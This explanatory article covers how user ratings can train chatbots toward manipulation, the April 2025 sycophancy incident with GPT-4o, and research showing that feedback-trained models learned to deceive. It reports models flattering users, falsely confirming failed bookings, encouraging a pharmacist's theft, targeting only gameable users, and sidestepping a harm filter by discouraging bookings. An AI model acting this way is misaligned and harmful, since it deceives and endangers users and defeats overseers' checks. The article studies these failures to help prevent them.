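# User feedback as a safeguard against manipulation by deployed AI chatbots

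## What user feedback loops are and what counts as manipulation

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. Companies keep changing their chatbots after release, guided partly by users' ratings and complaints, how long users stay, and whether they come back. A user feedback loop is this cycle of collecting users' reactions to a chatbot and using them to change it.

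These feedback loops matter for safety because chatbots sometimes flatter, deceive or pressure users, and often only the user sees it happen. But the user is also the one being flattered or pressured, which can distort their feedback. For example, someone who has just been told that her poem is a masterpiece may well give that response a thumbs-up.

### One thumbs-down and where it goes

Suppose a chatbot assures a woman that she can get a refund on a train ticket. At the station she learns that she can't, so she returns to the chat and presses the thumbs-down. This is explicit feedback, a judgement that a user gives on purpose, as is a written complaint. If she had instead closed the app and stayed away for a week, the company could have used that as implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a company treats as a judgement. Every user produces implicit feedback without trying to, but it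 is harder to interpret because people leave a chat both when the answer was useless and when it solved their problem.

Her click shares more than the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may use it for analysis, research or training after removing the link to the user's ID. Anthropic also does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes investigation harder, because a rated conversation on its own rarely shows how the advice turned out.

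The thumbs-down might next reach a member of staff as an alert. After OpenAI released an update in April 2025, its staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days and then withdrew the update, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

It might instead count towards a statistic used to decide what to release. The usual tool is the A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. For example, a company might give a new model to a small random group and check whether it gets a higher share of thumbs-up than the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings in these tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Usage figures are often engagement metrics, such as the number of people who open the app each day. These measure how many people use a product and how much, regardless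 of whether it does them good.

A thumbs-down can also become a training example. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response receives a score called the reward signal, and the developers adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the simplest case, a thumbs-up counts as plus one and a thumbs-down as minus one. Users can't rate every response that a training run produces, however, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and use its predictions as the reward signal. After training on many rated conversations, a reward model might give the confident answer about refunds a score of 0.8 before any user has seen it.

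### Feedback as an alarm and feedback as a target

The effect of a mistaken rating depends on which of these uses the company makes of it. When feedback works as an alarm, a rating prompts someone to read the conversation and decide whether the chatbot needs fixing. If the woman had pressed the thumbs-down out of annoyance at a correct answer, the reviewer would notice and move on. When feedback works as a target, the company trains a model to get higher ratings, or picks the candidate model with the higher ratings. Nobody has to read the conversations, so the mistake influences the model that the company releases.

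An A/B test can act as an alarm if a sudden fall in ratings prompts an inquiry. But a company that keeps releasing whichever version scores best is selecting for the score, even if it never trains on thumbs ratings. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility for recommender systems, the software that chooses posts and videos for people. Even if each version optimises only a short-term measure, repeated retraining and tuning could push the series towards long-term manipulative strategies that score well.

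Feedback also fails differently as an alarm than as a target. A user who enjoys being misled won't complain, so the alarm misses the harm, and the company knows about as much as it would without the button. If the company optimizes for that user's thumbs-up, misleading replies become more common. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes it a decent alarm. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it can mean that the answer was good or merely that it was pleasant.

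### Four answers to one question

Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or hiding what is going on, against what the person would want on reflection. To see how it differs from other kinds of influence, suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to leave his job and put his savings into a café. He adds that his father talked all his life about starting a business and never did, and he asks what the chatbot thinks of the plan. The company that runs the chatbot sells a business-planning service.

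The chatbot could try to persuade him with reasons. It might point out that, by his own figures, he can cover only four months' rent if trade starts slowly, and suggest that he keep the job until he can cover a year. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this rational persuasion, meaning that the goal is open, the evidence is relevant, and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

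Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A sycophantic answer would call a user's café plan inspired and tell him he was born to run a café. OpenAI found that its April 2025 update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Deception is usually defined as deliberately causing someone to believe something false. A chatbot would be deceiving a user if, for example, it said it had checked the neighbourhood for competing cafés and found none, when it had checked nothing.

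A manipulative answer can be entirely true. The chatbot could bring up his father, ask whether he wants his own children to tell the same story about him, and mention that the planning service is available today. This appeals to his shame without addressing whether the café can pay its rent. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane talks about real recent crashes.

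The categories overlap. Both Carroll and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour, including manipulation, so they need the word "rational" to distinguish persuasion that isn't manipulative. Sycophancy is only sometimes manipulation. A model may agree with everyone because its training rewarded agreement, without steering them towards anything in particular. But flattery that keeps a lonely person paying for a subscription she would rather cancel is manipulation by any reasonable standard. Coercion is different because it leaves a person's judgement intact and removes the acceptable alternatives.

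### Disputes over concealment and intent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, and they disagree partly about whether manipulation must be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably required, since a person who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), gives counterexamples such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but commonly called manipulative. A definition that covers both hidden influence and the exploitation of weaknesses would include overt cases like these as well as covert ones,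 but philosophers have objected that such "either-or" definitions don't explain what the two have in common.

Intent is the harder problem for chatbots. Some philosophers hold that manipulation is intentional by definition, in which case a language model may be incapable of it. Others require less than intent. In Noggle's survey, Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim at getting one's way while being reckless about the means, and that manipulators need not be aware of what they are doing. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes her inattentive relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents, though she has no conscious wish to do so. Michael Klenk argues that people manipulate when they are careless about whether their influence gives others any real reason to act.

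The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out many versions of an interface and keeps those that raise engagement. The algorithm could produce a design that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could conclude that manipulation does not require intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate, that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the designer is at fault for taking too little care.

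Lawyers also have to decide whether manipulation requires intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could impute intention to an AI system from its designers, the product's purpose, the user or foreseeable effects. The European Union's AI Act bans certain "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), but the ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even where nobody intended to manipulate, though the word "purposefully" seems to leave some room for argument.

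Without some condition about intent, a model that produced one harmful and covert reply by chance, while trying out random variations, would count as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they concede that no agreed test for this exists.

Researchers can still study a chatbot's effects while the dispute continues. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define manipulative patterns in dialogue by their observable impact on users, whether or not a developer intended them. Repeated measurement addresses most of the worry that a behaviour is accidental, because chance is unlikely to explain one that appears reliably and grows more frequent during training.

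Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They counted how often a model used manipulative cues, and separately measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict these changes. A company that only searches its logs for suspicious phrases may therefore misjudge the harm. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in every chat, so their experiments show more about what such a model can do than about how it behaves in everyday use.

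A study of effects must also decide what the person would have wanted on reflection, which is partly a value judgement. Noggle's survey cites Sarah Skwire, who accuses some critics of advertising of seeing manipulation wherever poorer people make choices the critics dislike. A company that reviews its users' conversations could easily do the same. Asking users again once they know how things turned out would partly reduce this risk.

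### Why a rating can part from the user's interest

Users' ratings can fail to reflect their interests, even though users presumably know what those interests are. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons for this.

People like validation and tend to reward answers that support their existing views. Williams and colleagues think users are especially likely to do this when rating, compared with paid raters. That seems right, since the man in the example has a personal stake in his café that a paid rater would not have.

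People also rate responses early, often before they can see the results. The café, for example, may take a year to fail. In its first statement on its April 2025 update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Training can make this worse, because current methods mostly maximise short-term outcomes and so put no weight on later regret.

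Users often cannot see what the system did. Williams and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that books flights through separate software. If the booking fails, the error appears only on the chatbot's side, and a user who reads that the flight is confirmed has every reason to be pleased. Care and scepticism help little here. Collecting more ratings also helps little, because averaging cancels random mistakes but not an error that every user shares.

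Finally, some people rate strategically because they want the model to behave badly. Companies have tended to assume that the many honest votes would outweigh theirs. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed on small open models that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could implant false claims that the model would then repeat to everyone. Such ratings may serve the person who gives them while harming other users.

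Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. A model engages in feedback gaming when it gets positive feedback by means that do not serve the user.

Training a chatbot on user ratings creates an incentive for manipulation. A reply can earn a higher rating by helping the user, or by changing what the user believes or feels so that they approve without being helped. The training process registers only the rating, so it reinforces equal gains equally, however they were achieved. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for a behaviour as existing when the behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training. This definition does not require anyone to intend the result or the model to want to deceive. The strength of the incentive depends on how easily the system can influence people and how much of the interaction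 the reward covers, since a series of replies can influence a person more than a single reply can. It also depends on how hard it is to earn approval honestly. A chatbot that cannot complete a booking cannot earn a thumbs-up by doing so, but it can still report that the booking went through. In simulations, Williams and colleagues found that models learned to do this.

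## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this incentive in its own product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for most users, and the new version began to flatter people. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them into a single model.

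*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose the April version. Engineers built many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the ChatGPT team considered the share of people who returned each day or week an important measure.

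### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once. CNN (2025) reported that they shared screenshots of ChatGPT giving them over-the-top praise. One person jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished.

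Some of the reported replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. Such reports come from users themselves, some of whom were deliberately trying to provoke bad replies, so they show what the model would say but are weaker evidence of how often it said it.

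By Sunday, after two days of watching early usage and feedback, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. This was quick because it needed no retraining, but it left the trained model unchanged. The Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

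On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and Altman said on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

### How the thumbs-up data changed the training

OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, which measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Developers give each signal a weight, and the weights determine which kinds of answer the training favors. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding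 sycophancy in check".

Adding a signal can have this effect even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the man with the café plan could get either a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal carries a tenth of the total weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.67 to 0.53. If it carries four tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.58. With these invented numbers, the ranking flips when the thumbs signal carries more than a third of the weight, and any two signals that rank the replies in opposite orders have a similar tipping point.

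In the same example, two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight towards users' approval would be harmless alone but would together pass the tipping point, so testing each change separately might miss the problem. OpenAI similarly found that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also cited a system prompt that had unintended effects at launch.

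Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause. They report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The thumbs data is therefore the best-supported cause. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same model retrained without that data, which would show how much the data contributed.

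Users' preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before April. People involved in its training told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. This may help explain why earlier versions were sycophantic too. Meta found a similar bias in its users' ratings.

### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI first checked the update with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had not turned the rule into a test that a new model had to pass. Its ongoing research on related problems,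 such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote soon after the incident that the company "hadn't run the right tests".

The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. A model that called a well-meaning user's bad plan brilliant would pass most of these tests. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but mainly to track progress over time.

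The company also had experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model felt slightly off, which was the only sign of a problem in any of the company's checks. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a different account. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But in the employees' account, OpenAI overrode a correct diagnosis rather than the vague unease it had described.

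The last check was the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. This was weak evidence because the test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If flattery gets a thumbs-up in training, it will probably get one in the test too. How often users return looks like a more independent measure, but people may also come back for the flattery.

OpenAI already had reason to be wary of usage figures. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people, which it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since unhappy people may chat more, but either way, a rise in use is weak evidence that a product is good for people.

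OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update, but the company's numbers were favourable. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its longer account, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI committed itself to several changes in how it releases models:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a launch. The company will act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results look good.
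- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the release process, alongside broader offline evaluations, better A/B tests and more tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates will go through an "alpha" phase first, in which users who have volunteered try the model and comment on it directly.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

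OpenAI had also made two promises about feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several default personalities.

The first item on the list matters most because it addresses the release decision itself. A sycophancy test helps with sycophancy, but the next fault may be one that nobody has thought to measure. A tester's unease may then again be the only warning, and a comment that the model "felt slightly off" is easy to discount when the metrics are good and a release date is near.

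Outsiders have had trouble judging whether OpenAI kept these promises. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 the company had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent verification. Legal action may bring out some of the evidence. In June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

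### Why complaints worked when ratings had failed

User feedback helped both to cause this fault and to expose it. Training on thumbs ratings made the model more flattering, and good A/B test results led OpenAI to release it. Within two days, users' complaints had helped convince the company to withdraw it.

One reason for the difference is probably that different people were judging. A thumbs-up comes from the user who has just been complimented, whereas a screenshot reaches thousands of people who have not been, and they find the flattery absurd. Complaints are also more specific. OpenAI could have learned from a lower share of thumbs-up only that something was wrong, but it could see the fault itself in a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a cereal café. The model had also been trained to earn good ratings, whereas the complaints served as a warning.

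But the complaints exposed only the most blatant sycophancy. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which staff called GG, and it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had noticed a sudden jump in flattery, and their outcry faded once OpenAI reversed it, although a good deal of flattery remained.

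OpenAI had received a less obvious warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. The senders were delighted, not complaining. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

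Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases are not limited to the April update, and it's impossible to tell from them how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But some users returned daily and talked for many hours as their beliefs became more detached from reality, and each would have counted as a success in the company's usage figures.

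### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that the older models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no transition period.

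Users protested immediately, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. On 8 August Altman promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. Altman said OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever retired GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him calling it a mistake to have suddenly removed models that people relied on for their work.

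The protesters wanted different things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the removal. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and about 13 per cent described depending on it, for example in creative work. Others objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users wanted. But they show that people often wanted GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery.

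OpenAI restored the model with restrictions. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how this rerouting became a separate grievance. In late October Altman told a live audience that some users really loved GPT-4o and that it was also harming some users. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

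The company was also under commercial pressure. That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January. OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons: only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and newer models now offered what people had missed, including a warmer style, more help with creative ideas, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers configure themselves.

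The usage figure is a weak argument, since only paying users had access to GPT-4o and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Even so, 0.1 per cent could mean hundreds of thousands of people. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. The announcement did not mention this reason.

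More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going eight months later. Some supporters now want OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that they can run it themselves. If OpenAI did this, it could no longer monitor or withdraw the model. Software developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that access is due to end on 14 January 2027.

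### When users demand what the company judged harmful

The first argument for giving in is that the model helped some people. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Adults are normally free to choose things that carry some risk, and a company should have good evidence before it overrides them. Taking the model away can also do harm. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, noted that people who already rely on a chatbot for advice may suffer if they lose it without warning.

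However, the protesters are a biased sample of users. A model that is good at making people feel understood will attract defenders whether or not it serves them well. People it has harmed are less likely to join the campaign, and some of them have died. Their experiences reach OpenAI by other routes, such as lawsuits and support groups. By February 2026, a California judge had agreed to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. The Human Line Project, a support group, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said that most involved GPT-4o. These are also biased samples, and OpenAI cannot determine from them or from the petitions how many people the model helped for each one it hurt.

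Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, offer some evidence that the company can separate what users loved from what did the damage, which would make the dilemma easier. They ran GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations and scored 2,100 replies. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy. For recognising a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.4 and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5, averaged 9.2. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse in one respect, because it more readily gave advice that should come from a professional.

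If these results hold, a chatbot can respond with as much empathy as GPT-4o and notice danger more often. But Keeman and Keeman used their own company's automated scoring tool, which may not detect whatever users felt they had lost. They also did not measure sycophancy, so the study does not show whether users missed GPT-4o's warmth or its agreement with them.

OpenAI eventually offered warmer successors and a choice of styles, which fits the more hopeful reading. This approach would work only if the company also tested for sycophancy at the warmest settings, which people attached to GPT-4o would be most likely to choose.

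A company in this position should probably treat a protest as good evidence of what people value and what they will lose if it is removed, but as poor evidence that the behaviour is safe. To judge safety, it needs other sources, such as reviews of conversations, clinicians' judgements and follow-up with users. It can then remove the harmful behaviour quickly and everything else slowly. Platformer argued that people should get at least several months' notice before a company retires a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice, although by then users had known for months that the model might be retired. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

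Giving users long notice before retiring a model is hard to defend if the model is still hurting people, so the notice period needs safeguards such as rerouting. The company should tell users about these safeguards and its real reason for retiring the model. OpenAI's announcement emphasised low usage and better successors, but users who hear only that a model has become unpopular have no reason to wonder whether it has been good for them.

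## Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI changed several things about GPT-4o at once, so we can't tell from its account what effect the thumbs data had by itself. Williams and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect in an experiment the previous year. They took safety-trained models and trained them further on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, the models were lying about bookings and encouraging people to take drugs.

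### From a rating to an update

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that began by answering almost all of the test messages safely. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model held thousands of short conversations with simulated users. Each started from a different situation, which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
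3. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest.
4. They updated the chatbot on these labels, then started again with the new version.

The researchers used scores because the simulators were bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, as real users do.

They updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single replies labelled good or bad. Many other training methods need two replies to the same message and a judgement about which is better, but thumbs ratings rarely come in such pairs because a user normally sees only one reply. KTO makes the good replies more likely than they were under a reference copy of the model, and the bad ones less likely.

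The model's replies vary at random, and training strengthens whatever the best-rated ones have in common. The researchers trained until the ratings stopped rising and then examined the highest-scoring version, because a company would probably choose that one. OpenAI had chosen HH in a similar way.

### What the models learned

In the therapy setting, simulated users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger. Many wanted permission to give in to it, and they rewarded the chatbot for giving that permission. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medicine from her workplace and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her she was only borrowing.

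Users in the political setting asked questions that revealed their views, which ranged from socialist to alt-right. The original model already tended to agree with users, and after training it agreed strongly, even with those whose views were the most extreme.

The booking setting did not require unusual users, because only the chatbot could see the errors. Every attempt to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event failed, and users gave low ratings when told. The model learned to report success falsely, carry on as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the user might not want to go after all.

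In the fourth setting, users who were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo, asked the chatbot for advice. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the simulation, users who took the risk always had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The result depends on this rule, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

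Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. A model trained only on the advice conversations also consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to that task.

### When only 2 per cent of users are gameable

In the experiments so far, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. That assumption is reasonable for the booking task but not for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable" and rewarded validation, while the others rewarded replies that were kind but set limits. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. For gameable users, the notes mentioned a trait such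 as relying heavily on the chatbot's advice.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating everyone else properly. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they made up a much larger share of users.

An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose that honest replies please 70 per cent of ordinary users but only 20 per cent of gameable users, while validating replies please 30 per cent and 90 per cent. A model could then follow one of three policies:

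| Policy | Ordinary users pleased (98% of users) | Gameable users pleased (2% of users) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 20% | 0.690 |
| Validates everyone | 30% | 90% | 0.312 |
| Validates only gameable users | 70% | 90% | 0.704 |

Validating everyone would lower ratings so much that no company would release the model. Validating only the gameable 2 per cent of users gives the highest average rating. The average rises by just 0.014, even though the model now treats those users entirely differently. An A/B test would need more than 8,000 rated conversations in each group to distinguish this gain from chance with reasonable confidence, and if it detected the gain, the new model would look slightly better.

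The third policy requires the model to tell the two groups apart. With these numbers, validation earns a higher expected rating only if the chance that a user is gameable exceeds about 36 per cent. When 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue has to be 28 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far. The researchers' notes distinguished the groups much more clearly than such a clue would. Real information about users would be messier, but a company's model may have months of someone's conversations to draw on.

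Williams and colleagues tested how much the clue mattered in populations where half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first.

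In another version, the two kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users. It now also did so by mistake in 20 per cent of conversations with the others, who had never rewarded bad advice.

In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training text mentions the city, and it can learn to recognise gameable users in the same way if it sees enough examples. A large company would have plenty, since two per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in August 2025 would have been 14 million people.

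Later work suggests that models differ in how readily they learn such distinctions. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic political preferences labelled with the user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, did so for only 3 to 4 per cent. The researchers ran this test once per model, so the difference may not be reliable.

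They also found that pooling feedback from both parties cut disagreement between two separately trained models from 32 per cent of questions to 4 per cent. Pooling would not necessarily protect gameable users, however, because the Mistral model had learned from a balanced mixture of both parties and still answered each differently.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the manipulation. They first added training examples from two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. This reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when the examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. One likely reason is that the examples taught the model to behave well in general, while the ratings still rewarded it for behaving harmfully with particular users.

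The second remedy was to filter the conversations before each update. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed any in which it judged that the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. The researchers tried several versions. One gave GPT-4o-mini a list of written principles, one had it score harm on a five-point scale, and one used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

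In the booking setting, the filter changed the manipulation from claiming that failed bookings had gone through to discouraging people from booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The model replies that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests starting with something shorter. This may be worse than the lie, because the user never learns that the booking failed, whereas they would have discovered the lie when they arrived at the festival.

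The judge could see the error messages, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. But a chatbot says nothing false when it wonders aloud whether someone will enjoy a festival, and a considerate assistant might occasionally do the same. To recognize the manipulation, the judge would have needed to notice that the chatbot raised these doubts only after a booking had failed.

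The filter failed for a different reason in the therapy setting. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. Suppose the judge passes two replies to a man who wants to gamble, one that urges caution and one that sympathises with his wish for some excitement. Neither is harmful, but he rates the sympathetic reply higher. Training then makes the model more sympathetic, and its replies go a little further in the next round. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost all of the therapy conversations it checked, because training on the few that passed had moved the model towards harmful replies.

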